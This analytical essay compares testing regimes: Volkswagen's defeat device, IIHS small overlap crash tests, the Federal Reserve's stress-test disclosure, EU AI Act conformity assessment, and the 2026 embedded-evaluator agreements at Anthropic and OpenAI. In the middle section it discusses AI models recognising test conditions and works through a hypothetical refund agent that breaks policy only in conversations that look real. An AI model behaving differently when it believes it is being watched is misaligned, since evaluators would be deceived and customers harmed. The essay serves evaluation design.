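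The case of the 3.0-litre engine shows that asking a carmaker directly can achieve little. CARB had asked Audi whether its 3.0-litre cars had the same problem, and in March 2015 Audi's staff said they did not. CARB approved the 2016 models the next day. On 25 September, EPA announced extra tests to look for defeat devices in all carmakers' vehicles, according to The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015). Less than six weeks later, it issued a second notice, for the 3.0-litre cars. Volkswagen denied the charge that day, but Audi conceded it later in the month.

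Written confirmations like the one Chatbot Arena now requires may make honest developers more careful, but Volkswagen's applications also included a signed statement of compliance.

### The untested side

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, crash-tests cars and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor, but does not approve them. Carmakers compete for its safety awards. In 2012 it introduced the small overlap test, which imitates a car hitting a tree or pole with one front corner. The outer 25% of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour (64 km/h). Most of the car's main front structure misses the barrier, so the cabin has to withstand much of the force.

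At first, only about 10% of the cars were rated good, and 40% were rated poor. According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 manufacturers then changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three quarters of those earned a good rating. IIHS had tested the driver's side because every car has a driver but not always a passenger. In 2016 it ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good ratings.

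| Model | Provisional passenger-side rating | Visible difference between the sides | What happened on the passenger's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson | Good | No | Slightly more damage, within normal variation |
| Buick Encore | Acceptable | No | Structure held equally well, but the driver dummy's head slid between the airbags |
| Honda CR-V | Acceptable | No | Slightly more damage, within normal variation |
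| Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | No | Structure pushed much further into the cabin |
| Nissan Rogue | Marginal | Yes | Structure pushed in 25 cm further, and the door hinge pillar tore off |
| Subaru Forester | Marginal | No | Structure pushed much further into the cabin |
| Toyota RAV4 | Poor | Yes | Structure pushed in 33 cm further, and the door opened |

Mueller and Nolan (2016), in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, attribute the different ratings mainly to deeper damage on the passenger's side. An inspection would have missed some of the differences between the two sides. The Forester and the CX-5 looked the same on both sides, but their makers had probably used a stronger or slightly thicker material on the driver's side only.

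Cars are never perfectly symmetrical. For example, the parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals can brace the driver's footwell. That may explain the small differences between sides in the Tucson and the CR-V, but it hardly explains the 33 cm difference in the RAV4. The RAV4's driver-side rating rose from poor in 2013 to good for the 2015 model, but Toyota did not make the same improvements on the passenger side, according to News Sniffer's *Risks Higher for Front-Seat Passengers in Some S.U.V. Crashes, Tests Show*.

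IIHS also ran its older moderate overlap test, in which 40% of the car's width hits the barrier, on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the CR-V. Both did about as well as on the driver's side. IIHS explains that many carmakers sell the same models in right-hand-drive countries, where similar tests hit the other side, whereas no other organisation ran the small overlap test. This fits the view that carmakers protect whichever side is tested, although two cars are a small sample and the moderate overlap test is easier to pass.

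IIHS was not surprised and did not accuse carmakers of deceiving anyone. David Zuby, its research chief, said it had encouraged them to improve the driver's side first if that helped them upgrade more models quickly. It had hoped they would extend the protection to passengers later.

### When the passenger's side counted

IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017 and required a good or acceptable result for its highest award for 2018. Of the 13 midsize cars in the first group, 10 were rated good, one acceptable and two marginal, according to IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017). None had a poor or marginal structure. The most common weakness was the airbags, which did not reliably protect the passenger's head in five cars.

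These were different models from the SUVs of 2016, so the results are not a strict before-and-after comparison. IIHS believes some manufacturers had prepared for the test, because it had said in 2016 that it was considering a passenger-side rating. The government was also considering a similar crash test. Subaru's Outback did well, but its Forester kept the marginal rating through the 2018 model year, as one would expect if carmakers made the change when they redesigned a model.

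Progress was uneven for a while. In a later round, five of seven small SUVs got a good rating, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*. FenderBender (2018) reported that six of eight midsize SUVs were rated good or acceptable, but the tests also found a structural collapse and an airbag that did not inflate. By 2023, nearly every car IIHS tested earned a good rating on both sides, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023).

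The same thing had happened in the back seat. IIHS had run its moderate overlap test since 1995 with one dummy, in the driver's seat, and by 2022 all new cars passed easily. It then added a second dummy behind the driver. IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* (2022) reports that all 15 small SUVs in the first group had good ratings in the old test, but only two were rated good in the new one and nine were rated poor. One of the nine was the Tucson, the only model that had done well on both sides in 2016. Carmakers had added airbags and better seat belts in the front but seldom in the back.

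### A real improvement and a false one

A driver in a car with a good small overlap rating is 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than a driver in one with a poor rating. IIHS calculated this from crashes between 2012 and 2020, adjusting for car type, car weight and driver characteristics. The benefit in small overlap crashes is probably larger, but the federal data do not identify those crashes. For the original moderate overlap test, IIHS (2025) reports a 46% lower risk in head-on crashes between similar cars. Carmakers had designed their cars for published tests, which made drivers safer.

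The RAV4's good rating was accurate for drivers, because its steel behaved the same way in a laboratory and against a tree. The rating did not show how well the car protected the passenger. Volkswagen's laboratory result did not hold even for the same engine on an ordinary road, because the software changed how the emission controls worked.

A refund agent could have either fault. If all 100 test tasks are in English and the developer works only on English conversations, the agent's score would be a fair guide to how it handles English requests but not Spanish ones. Adding Spanish tasks would reveal the problem. If the agent instead recognises the test customers by their identical account dates, adding more tasks with the same customers would not help. The evaluator would have to vary the dates or watch the agent serve real customers.

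### What each remedy can catch

Volkswagen's cars passed US checks, which were more extensive than Europe's. ICCT (2015) found that US regulators repeated about 15% of the tests on new models. Carmakers also had to test customers' cars after about 16,000 and 80,000 km. This came to about 2,000 tests, and the results were public. In the EU, nobody repeated the approval tests. Only some member states tested cars in use, and the results had no legal consequences.

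Repeating a test catches a carmaker that invents its results or submits a specially prepared car, but not one whose software detects the test, because the software will detect it whoever runs it. Cars A and B, for example, passed the standard cycle in CARB's own laboratory.

Tests on ordinary roads exposed Volkswagen, and the EU was already preparing to make such tests part of approval. ICCT (2014) collected results from 15 diesel cars on 97 trips. Nearly all the European data came from members of the group drafting the EU's on-road test. The EU made that test binding for new models in 2017, at first allowing emissions up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit.

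The allowance exists because weather, traffic and hills change the result. In the West Virginia study, repeated laboratory tests of the same car differed by only a few thousandths of a gram per kilometre, while car B's long motorway journey averaged 0.26 g/km with a standard deviation of 0.21. A realistic test is harder for a car's software to recognise, but it needs a wider margin or more trips, and a carmaker can make use of the margin.

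The EU also added checks on cars already on sale. According to the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), a 2013 review, before the Volkswagen scandal, had found that the approval system worked but needed such checks. The EU now requires each member state to test at least one car for every 40,000 new registrations in the previous year. The European Commission can run its own tests and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car.

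The same European Union regulation also covers technical services. Carmakers pay these bodies, so a lenient one could attract more business. Under the regulation, each country has an authority that assesses, approves and monitors its technical services. EU law treats the outside bodies that check some AI products similarly. Better supervision should reduce favouritism, but it would not have exposed Volkswagen, since a strict and honest laboratory would have measured the same low emissions on the standard cycle.

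The European reforms came close together, so it is hard to say how much each one changed the cars. The evidence from IIHS is clearer, because passenger protection improved soon after IIHS began to count it. Mays reported for Cars.com that IIHS was also considering testing one randomly chosen side, as it did for roof strength. That would have needed only one crash per model, and a carmaker that strengthened only one side would have had an even chance of a bad rating. IIHS instead rated each side separately, which lets buyers see both results but requires more tests. To save time, it accepted carmakers' own videos and data for the passenger's side and ran occasional audits.

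### A hidden test can still be recognised

If EPA had kept its drive cycle secret, much as the US Federal Reserve once did with the models in its bank stress tests, Volkswagen's engineers could not have programmed that exact sequence of speeds into the cars. But the software could still have recognised a test from the position of the steering wheel, because a car on rollers covers many kilometres without being steered, whatever the sequence of speeds.

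AI models can also detect such general signs. In the EvalDetectBench study, they rated test records as more test-like than records of real use 76% to 89% of the time. The Volkswagen case suggests a way to estimate what a model could do with this ability.

The refund agent might break the shop's policy only when a conversation looks clearly real. If a model's ratings of test and real conversations follow bell curves of equal width, a model at the top of that range could set its threshold so that only 5% of test tasks look real enough, and about 54% of real conversations would still meet it. The evaluator would see a few violations in 100 tasks, while the shop's customers would experience them in about half of their conversations. For a model at the bottom of the range, about 26% of real conversations would meet the threshold. Volkswagen's first version was similarly cautious about leaving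 test mode, and some cars seem to have stayed in it on the road until parts failed. A refund agent would not be damaged by following the policy more often than necessary.

This calculation shows what is possible and is not evidence that models do it. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the switch on purpose, and someone with the source code could in principle have found it. A language model might develop a similar habit in training without anyone intending it, and there would be no line of code to look for.

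The refund shop's closest equivalent of a road test is to have a person grade a random sample of real conversations and compare the result with the agent's test score. Volkswagen's emissions differed so much between laboratory and road that testing two cars was enough to show it. The gap for an agent could be much smaller. If the agent got 95 of 100 test tasks right but handled only 88% of real requests correctly, the shop could easily miss the difference with a sample of 100 conversations and would need about 400 to be fairly sure of detecting it.

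By then, some customers would already have been given the wrong answer. The shop could avoid this by giving the agent real requests before launch and letting staff make the final decisions. The conversations would then be genuine, but an agent that can check the order database might notice that none of its refunds go through.

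## Bank stress tests: the Federal Reserve's move from secret to published models

Unlike the public drive cycle that Volkswagen's software recognised, the Federal Reserve's bank stress tests were partly secret. The Fed, the US central bank, told banks which hypothetical recession it would use, but withheld most of the formulas that it used to calculate their losses. Banks objected that they could not contest a calculation they could not see, and sued the Fed. In September 2026 the Fed adopted rules that open its models and scenarios to public comment every year.

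### An imagined recession

Congress required stress tests after the financial crisis of 2007–09. The Fed tests the largest US banks every year and most of those with assets between $100 billion and $250 billion every other year. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39% (Federal Reserve, 2026).

The Fed takes each bank's balance sheet on a fixed date and projects the bank's income and losses over the next nine quarters. It uses 21 linked models, which it describes in *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025). For most loans, the projected loss is the chance of default, times the amount the borrower would owe at default, times the share of that amount the bank would not recover. If borrowers who owe 10% of a $10 billion portfolio default and the bank recovers half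 of what they owe, it loses $500 million. The Fed assumes that the balance sheet does not shrink during the recession, so a bank cannot pass by planning to stop lending.

Since 2020 the result has helped to set how much capital a bank must hold. Capital is the shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. The Fed measures it as a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. The part that depends on the test is called the stress capital buffer:

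buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest projected ratio + four quarters of planned dividends

Suppose a bank has $100 billion in risk-weighted assets and a capital ratio of 12%. If the Fed projects a fall to 9% and the bank plans dividends worth 0.5%, its buffer is 3.5%, or $3.5 billion, above the ordinary minimum. An error of one percentage point in the Fed's projection would change the buffer by $1 billion.

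### What the banks could see

Banks already knew a good deal about the tests before 2025. The Fed announced the year's scenario by 15 February, had explained since 2013 how it designed scenarios, and published each bank's projected losses and capital ratios every June. It described its models only broadly until 2018. From 2019 it also listed the main variables, gave more information on certain equations, and showed how the models worked on hypothetical loan portfolios, as Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020) explains. It still did not publish the full equations or their coefficients, which determine, for example, how many more defaults the model predicts for each extra percentage point of unemployment.

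NIST does the reverse in its face recognition tests, where it publishes the scoring formula and keeps the photos secret. The Fed could announce its scenario without banks rearranging their loans to suit it, because the test used balance sheets from 31 December, before the announcement. A bank that wanted to prepare for the next year's test had to guess the scenario.

### Gaming a known model

Suppose a bank has $10 billion in mortgages spread across the country and is considering moving the money into mortgages in one region where house prices have risen very fast. The bank's own staff expect a recession to hit that region hard. The Fed's model in this example does not include regional differences and accounts only for the borrowers' incomes, which are good there.

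| | Mortgages across the country | Mortgages in the one region |
|---|---|---|
| Loss the Fed's model projects | $500 million (5%) | $400 million (4%) |
| Loss in an actual recession | $500 million (5%) | $900 million (9%) |
| Interest earned per year | $600 million | $700 million |

If the bank moves the money, it earns $100 million more each year. Its projected losses fall by $100 million, so its capital buffer falls by the same amount (leaving aside taxes and the extra interest), but its real losses in a recession would rise by $400 million.

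With secret models, a bank could look for such gaps only by comparing its own estimates with the results it got once a year. With the published equations and coefficients, it can calculate the projected loss on any loan before making it, as often as it likes. Publishing the model is therefore much like lifting a submission limit on an AI test, except that the bank still has to guess the scenario.

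Even without intending to deceive anyone, a bank manager who compares the return on each kind of loan with the capital it requires will gradually favor the loans whose risk the model underestimates. Other banks using the published model will favor those loans too, so a mistake in it could leave many banks exposed to the same region.

### When secrecy stops useful lending

Secrecy also has a drawback. In the mathematical model in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023), banks game the regulator's formula if they know it, but if they don't, they may avoid assets that would benefit society, for fear of failing the test.

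A much simpler example with invented numbers shows the reasoning. A bank can put money into business loans or into safe government bonds, which earn nothing extra. It knows whether the loans on offer are sound or shaky. If it lends, the regulator's model will pass it 70% of the time if the loans are sound and 40% of the time if they are shaky. A cautious bank that lends gains 10 if it passes and loses 30 if it fails, because it then has to raise capital. It will lend only if its expected probability of passing, *p*, makes 10*p* greater than 30(1 − *p*), so *p* must be above 75%. An adventurous bank gains 60 if it passes and loses the same 30 if it fails, so it will lend whenever *p* is above 33%.

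The table shows how often each bank would make each kind of loan. In the easier test, the model passes sound loans 80% of the time and shaky ones 50%.

| Test | Cautious bank: sound loans | Cautious bank: shaky loans | Adventurous bank: sound loans | Adventurous bank: shaky loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, secret | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Strict, published | 70% | 40% | 70% | 40% |
| Easier, secret | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
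| Strict, with a warning about half of the loans that would fail | 85% | 0% | 85% | 70% |

Under the strict secret test, the cautious bank makes no loans, although most of the sound ones would have passed. Publishing the model brings back 70% of the sound loans but also lets through the 40% of shaky loans that the model wrongly approves. An easier secret test works better with this bank, which can then risk the sound loans but not the shaky ones. Leitner and Williams likewise find that a regulator can keep banks from lending too little by making the test easier.

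They also find that some disclosure may still be best, for example if banks have a high appetite for risk or if a capital shortage does little harm. Secrecy does not deter the adventurous bank, but publishing the model at least stops it from making the loans that would fail.

The last row is a form of partial disclosure. If the regulator warns the bank about half of the loans that would fail, getting no warning slightly raises the bank's estimate of its chance of passing. A cautious bank that gets no warning has an 82% chance of passing (70 cases out of 85) if its loans are sound, so it lends. If its loans are shaky, the chance is only 57%, so it does not. In Leitner and Williams's model, the best partial disclosure can be a simple cutoff, where the regulator discloses on one side and stays silent on the other. That result assumes that disclosure can only increase or only decrease across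 the range of possible models. Without this restriction, the best rule is to disclose most somewhere in the middle and less towards both ends.

To use these results, a regulator would have to know how much risk each bank likes and how often the regulator's own model is wrong, which are the things it is least likely to know. The analysis is more useful for showing that the difficulty of a test matters, as well as whether the test is secret or public.

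### Rewards that nobody can predict

Economists have studied a similar question in the workplace, with the kind of model that Truong and colleagues use to argue for private test content. Suppose an employee has ten hours to divide between two tasks. If the employer pays 2 per hour for the first task and 1 for the second, the employee spends all ten hours on the first and earns 20. If the employer doesn't reveal which task pays 2 and which pays 1, ten hours on a single task will earn either 20 or 10, while five hours on each will earn 15 for certain. An employee who dislikes risk will split the time evenly, and the employer gets both tasks done.

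The uncertainty works only because the employee dislikes risk. Someone who cares only about average pay earns 15 on average either way and has no reason to split the time. Opaque rewards also work only if the employee spends the time on those two tasks. A bank can buy government bonds instead, just as an employee who cannot tell what the employer wants may look for another job.

Publishing stress test results raises a different problem from publishing the model, one that would exist even if nobody could game the test. Banks protect themselves by sharing risks with one another. *Stress tests and information disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2018) shows that disclosing information about individual banks can destroy these arrangements, because nobody wants to share risks with a bank already known to be weak. Sometimes, however, banks will share risks only if the regulator discloses some information.

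### The lawsuit and the new rules

In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would seek public comment on its models and scenarios. Banking trade groups still sued that month. In October 2025 the Fed published the models with their equations, variables, coefficients and known limitations, and invited comments until January 2026. It also proposed to repeat the process every year. The ABA Banking Journal (2025), published by one of the groups that had sued, reports that Governor Michael Barr cast the only vote against.

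While the Fed was considering the comments, it kept the existing buffers until 2027, according to Bloomberg's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026). The June 2026 test therefore did not affect any bank's capital requirement. All 32 banks stayed above the minimum.

The Fed's board adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). They are largely the same as the proposals, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade de teste*, a Brazilian news report. Every year the Fed will invite comments on the scenarios and any material change to the models. It will also test banks with large trading businesses against two sudden market shocks and count only the larger loss. This should make it harder for banks to prepare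 for the test with a hedge (an investment meant to offset losses) that works against only one kind of shock.

From 2028 the buffer will depend on the average of a bank's two most recent results. If a bank's projected fall in capital varies by chance between 3 and 4 points, its buffer could change by a full point in a year under the old rule, but by at most half a point under the new one. The Fed expects its changes together to cut the yearly swings by about half without materially changing the total capital banks must hold. But when a bank actually becomes riskier, averaging means that only half of the increase shows up in the first year.

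The trade groups told an Ohio federal court on 3 December that they were dropping their case, according to Hill (2026), *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*.

### Bowman's case for openness

Members of the Fed's board explained their votes on the October 2025 proposals in separate statements, each titled *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*. Bowman (2025), the vice chair for supervision, argues mainly that the process was unfair to banks. The test determines how much capital a bank must hold, yet banks could not see how the Fed arrived at the figure. She adds that requirements changed unreasonably from year to year and that banks had no meaningful way to appeal. She was disappointed that the Fed, which had known of these complaints for years, acted only when a lawsuit seemed inevitable.

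She also expects the test to become more accurate. If a secret model overestimates the losses on a type of loan, banks have to hold too much capital against it, and nobody outside the Fed can show that the model is wrong. Miran (2025), another governor, similarly wrote that the test had never faced the rigorous examination that public comment would bring. Kupiec, in *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, had argued from data on the 2008 crisis that inaccurate models and a lack of transparency could lead to costly misallocation of banks' resources.

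Published models also make planning easier, because a bank and its investors can estimate how much capital a new line of business will need. Bowman wants to prevent the harm that Leitner and Williams describe, in which a cautious bank avoids sound loans because it can't predict the test result. But she also has to assume that public comments will correct more errors in the models than banks will exploit.

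### Barr's dissent

Barr (2025) expects banks to move into assets they believe are riskier than the published models indicate. He also expects them to adjust their balance sheets before the test, or to buy temporary hedges that they could not realistically maintain in a crisis. He notes that the staff who wrote the proposal accepted that gaming would increase but did not try to estimate by how much.

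He worries about the comments because banks will object where a model is too harsh and keep quiet where it is too lenient. Even if every objection is correct, the Fed would fix only the errors that raise capital requirements, so the requirements would fall over time. Bowman would answer that academics and analysts can comment too. That helps only if they examine 21 models as thoroughly as the banks, which have billions of dollars at stake.

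Barr fears the yearly process will make the models slow to change while banks keep inventing new products. He also thinks banks will neglect their own risk analysis and run their business to suit the Fed's models, so they all overlook the same dangers. Once banks can predict their results, they may keep less capital above the required amount.

Barr's most specific figure is for the effect of changing the models, not of publishing them. If the Fed had used its new credit, market and operational risk models in the 2024 or 2025 test, projected capital ratios would have been about one percentage point higher, or roughly $115 billion. The Fed expected a new model of banks' revenue to offset much of this. Barr doubts the offset will last, because the revenue model relies on estimates from the banking industry, which would have a reason to make them optimistic. The $115 billion figure therefore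 doesn't measure gaming, and nobody has published one that does.

Banking Dive reported that Barr would rather separate the test from binding capital requirements. With less at stake, banks would have less reason to game the test, and the Fed could keep changing it. But the Fed would need another way to set capital buffers, and banks would have the same motive to game that.

The two sides disagree about whether secret models hide larger errors than publication would cause. The 2027 test will be the first to count under the new rules, but it may not settle the question. If banks shifted into assets whose losses the models underestimate, their results would look good until an actual recession. Barr's point that publication is hard to reverse therefore deserves some weight. The Fed could return to secrecy only by replacing its models with substantially different ones.

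### What the Fed still keeps back

Little of the calculation remains secret. Outsiders can examine the formulas but cannot rerun the test for a particular bank, because the detailed loan data each bank reports to the Fed are still confidential. The Fed also intends to use the tests to privately inform its supervisors about possible weaknesses, according to *Fed's Bowman says changes to bank stress test coming soon* (Schroeder, 2026).

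When a bank makes a loan, the main thing it doesn't know about the stress test is the next scenario, and the Fed now explains in more detail how it will choose one. It therefore matters even more than before whether the Fed publishes the scenario before or after the date of the balance sheets it tests. When it first published a scenario for comment, in October 2025, it was still using balance sheets from 31 December, so banks had about two months to adjust, although in the end the result did not count. The Fed proposed moving the date to 30 September to make room for the comments. As long as it publishes the scenario after that date, banks will again have to settle their balance sheets before seeing it.

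### An appeal without an answer key

The banks' complaint would apply to any sequestered AI test with serious consequences. Suppose the refund agent must pass 95 of 100 tasks but is scored at 93 because the grader wrongly rejects refunds paid in two instalments. The developer loses the contract and can't find out why. CORE-Bench also had a faulty grader, but in that case the developer could read the test. A bank could use the law to force the Fed to explain itself, whereas a developer who agreed to a private test may have no such right.

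The evaluator can offer an appeal without revealing the tasks in use. It can publish the scoring rules, let an independent reviewer examine the disputed tasks in confidence, and release old tasks once it has replaced them. The Fed could not easily have released its old models, because it keeps most of them from one year to the next and would have revealed the current ones.

Barr's objection to one-sided comments also applies to these appeals. Say the refund agent handles 90 of the 100 tasks correctly, and the grader wrongly fails three of those and wrongly passes three of the other ten. The errors cancel out, so the score is 90. If the developer appeals only the failures, the score rises to 93. The reviewer should therefore also check a random sample of the passes.

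The case for publishing the whole test is much weaker for AI. A bank can game the Fed's model only where the model is wrong, because where it is right, lowering projected losses makes the bank safer. But leaked refund tasks and answers raise a developer's score even if the grader makes no mistakes. The refund policy is closer to the Fed's model, and publishing it does little harm.

A bank also has to own the assets that improve its result. The loans appear in the data it reports, so the Fed can see if it has moved $10 billion into one region's mortgages. If the loans go bad, the bank's shareholders lose money. Training on leaked tasks costs a developer almost nothing, and an evaluator would find it hard to detect by inspecting the model's billions of parameters.

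The Fed tests the same banks repeatedly, so it can correct a model that banks have exploited and raise their buffers the following year. An evaluator who approves an agent once, before release, can't make a similar correction unless the contract provides for further tests. But the evaluator can replace a leaked task overnight. The Fed has to publish a material change to a model and respond to public comments before it can fix a weakness, and banks can read about the weakness in the meantime.

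## Who runs the test: European AI law and the evaluator agreements of 2026

AI developers can mostly decide who tests their systems and what the testers see and publish. A bank, by contrast, must hand over its loan data if the Federal Reserve demands it, and cannot choose another examiner. European law will limit AI developers' freedom for some uses of AI. Elsewhere, that freedom depends largely on contracts. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

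### Which systems need an outside check in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Before selling such a system, the developer (or "provider", in the Act) must show that the system meets these requirements, a process called conformity assessment. Some developers may do this themselves, while others need a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a national authority, much like the technical services that test cars.

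A system can be high-risk because it is a product that already needs an outside check under EU law, such as many medical devices, or because it helps keep such a product safe. It can also be high-risk because of its use. The Act lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A listed system is exempt from the requirements if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares material for a person's decision. This exemption never applies to systems that profile people.

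| System | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as ranking job applicants | The developer |
| Biometrics, where the developer has fully applied the EU's official technical standards | The developer or a notified body, as the developer prefers |
| Biometrics, where those standards are missing or the developer has applied only some of them | A notified body |
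| AI in a product that already needs an outside check | The body that checks the product, which also covers the AI requirements |

If police or immigration authorities will use a biometric system that needs assessment by a notified body, a public supervisory authority does the assessment instead. Verification software, such as that used at passport gates, is not on the biometrics list.

The requirements were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from August 2027. The technical standards were late, so the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Even then, outside evaluators will examine few of the listed systems before release, unless the Commission uses its power to extend the notified-body procedure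 to more of them.

### What a notified body may see

A developer that assesses itself checks its own quality management, its technical documentation and whether it followed the design process it describes. The Act requires the developer to test the system before release against measures and thresholds set in advance. It does not require the developer to keep the test data from its engineers, which the FDA recommends for medical software.

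A notified body examines the quality management and the documentation for each system. It gets full access to the training, validation and test data, as far as its task requires, and can ask for more evidence or more tests. If the developer's tests do not satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself. It can see the trained model and its parameters only after all other reasonable means have failed and it has made a reasoned request, and this access is subject to trade secret law.

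At NIST, the evaluator holds data that the developer never sees. Under the AI Act, the developer gives its data to the evaluator, called a notified body. The notified body may write secret tests, but it must do so only if it finds the developer's own tests inadequate. A developer that has tuned its system to its own test data could therefore pass if the documents look sound.

The Act is stricter about independence. A notified body must be independent of the developer, the developer's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not help design or sell high-risk AI, and it may not offer consultancy that compromises its judgement. The developer still chooses the body and pays its fee. To make it harder to shop around, the developer must declare that it has not lodged the same application elsewhere, and notified bodies tell one another which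 certificates they have refused.

A certificate lasts up to four years for the listed uses and five for products. A developer needs a new assessment sooner if it makes a "substantial modification", a change that it did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Changes to a system that keeps learning after sale do not count if the developer described them in advance, which is similar to the FDA's plans for updates. UK AISI lists further reasons to test again, such as agent frameworks released by other people or new tools linked to the model. These can make a model more capable without its developer changing anything, so they would not trigger a new assessment in the EU.

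### How far this reaches AI agents

The Act classifies agents by purpose, like any other AI system. The refund agent is not high-risk, so its developer needs no conformity assessment, but customers must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine. If the shop also let the agent judge customers' creditworthiness for paying in instalments, the agent would be high-risk, though the developer could still assess it alone.

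An agent's developer may replace the underlying language model several times a year. If the developer had not planned for a replacement and it affects compliance, the agent needs a new assessment. It is unclear whether a developer can avoid this by writing "we will replace the model from time to time" in its documentation, since nobody could have tested a model that did not yet exist.

The company that makes the language model has separate duties. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them and try to provoke failures, but do not need a notified body. A voluntary EU code of practice from 2025 calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the legal duties and evaluate models itself. The maker of the refund agent's model is therefore more likely to face outside scrutiny than the company that built the agent.

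### Six METR employees at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October 2026. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on the same risks, but may not share customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but will generally try to share it if a question depends on it.

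Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to redact information in narrow categories set beforehand. METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content.

Only METR has these terms so far. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes two lower tiers. In the lowest, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio is in this tier and reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public.

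Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, where examiners have desks inside the largest banks, but acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner works for a public authority, and the bank cannot end the supervision.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

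| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Independent findings, subject to redaction |
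| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models, test results and researchers | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

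Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to and can withhold information on grounds such as security or intellectual property. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but Apollo's announcement contains the same limits. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal chat, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

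OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Critics have become less patient because OpenAI dismissed three safety employees. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in. He called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

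The evaluators get much less access than an employee has, as Korbak and Von Arx say, but the narrow scopes make some of the work easier to judge. Apollo will assess four stated claims that could each turn out to be false, including that training did not reward subversion and that models have not attempted it during internal use. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

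### Who decides what the public reads

The terms improved quickly during 2026. In June, METR noted in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the text. On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over embedded evaluators, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express that cited people familiar with the talks. By 8 October, the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had changed.

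The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Proposals included having company employees watch the embedded teams work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that established evaluators controlled their methods and conclusions. Anthropic kept the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek the right to approve whole reports.

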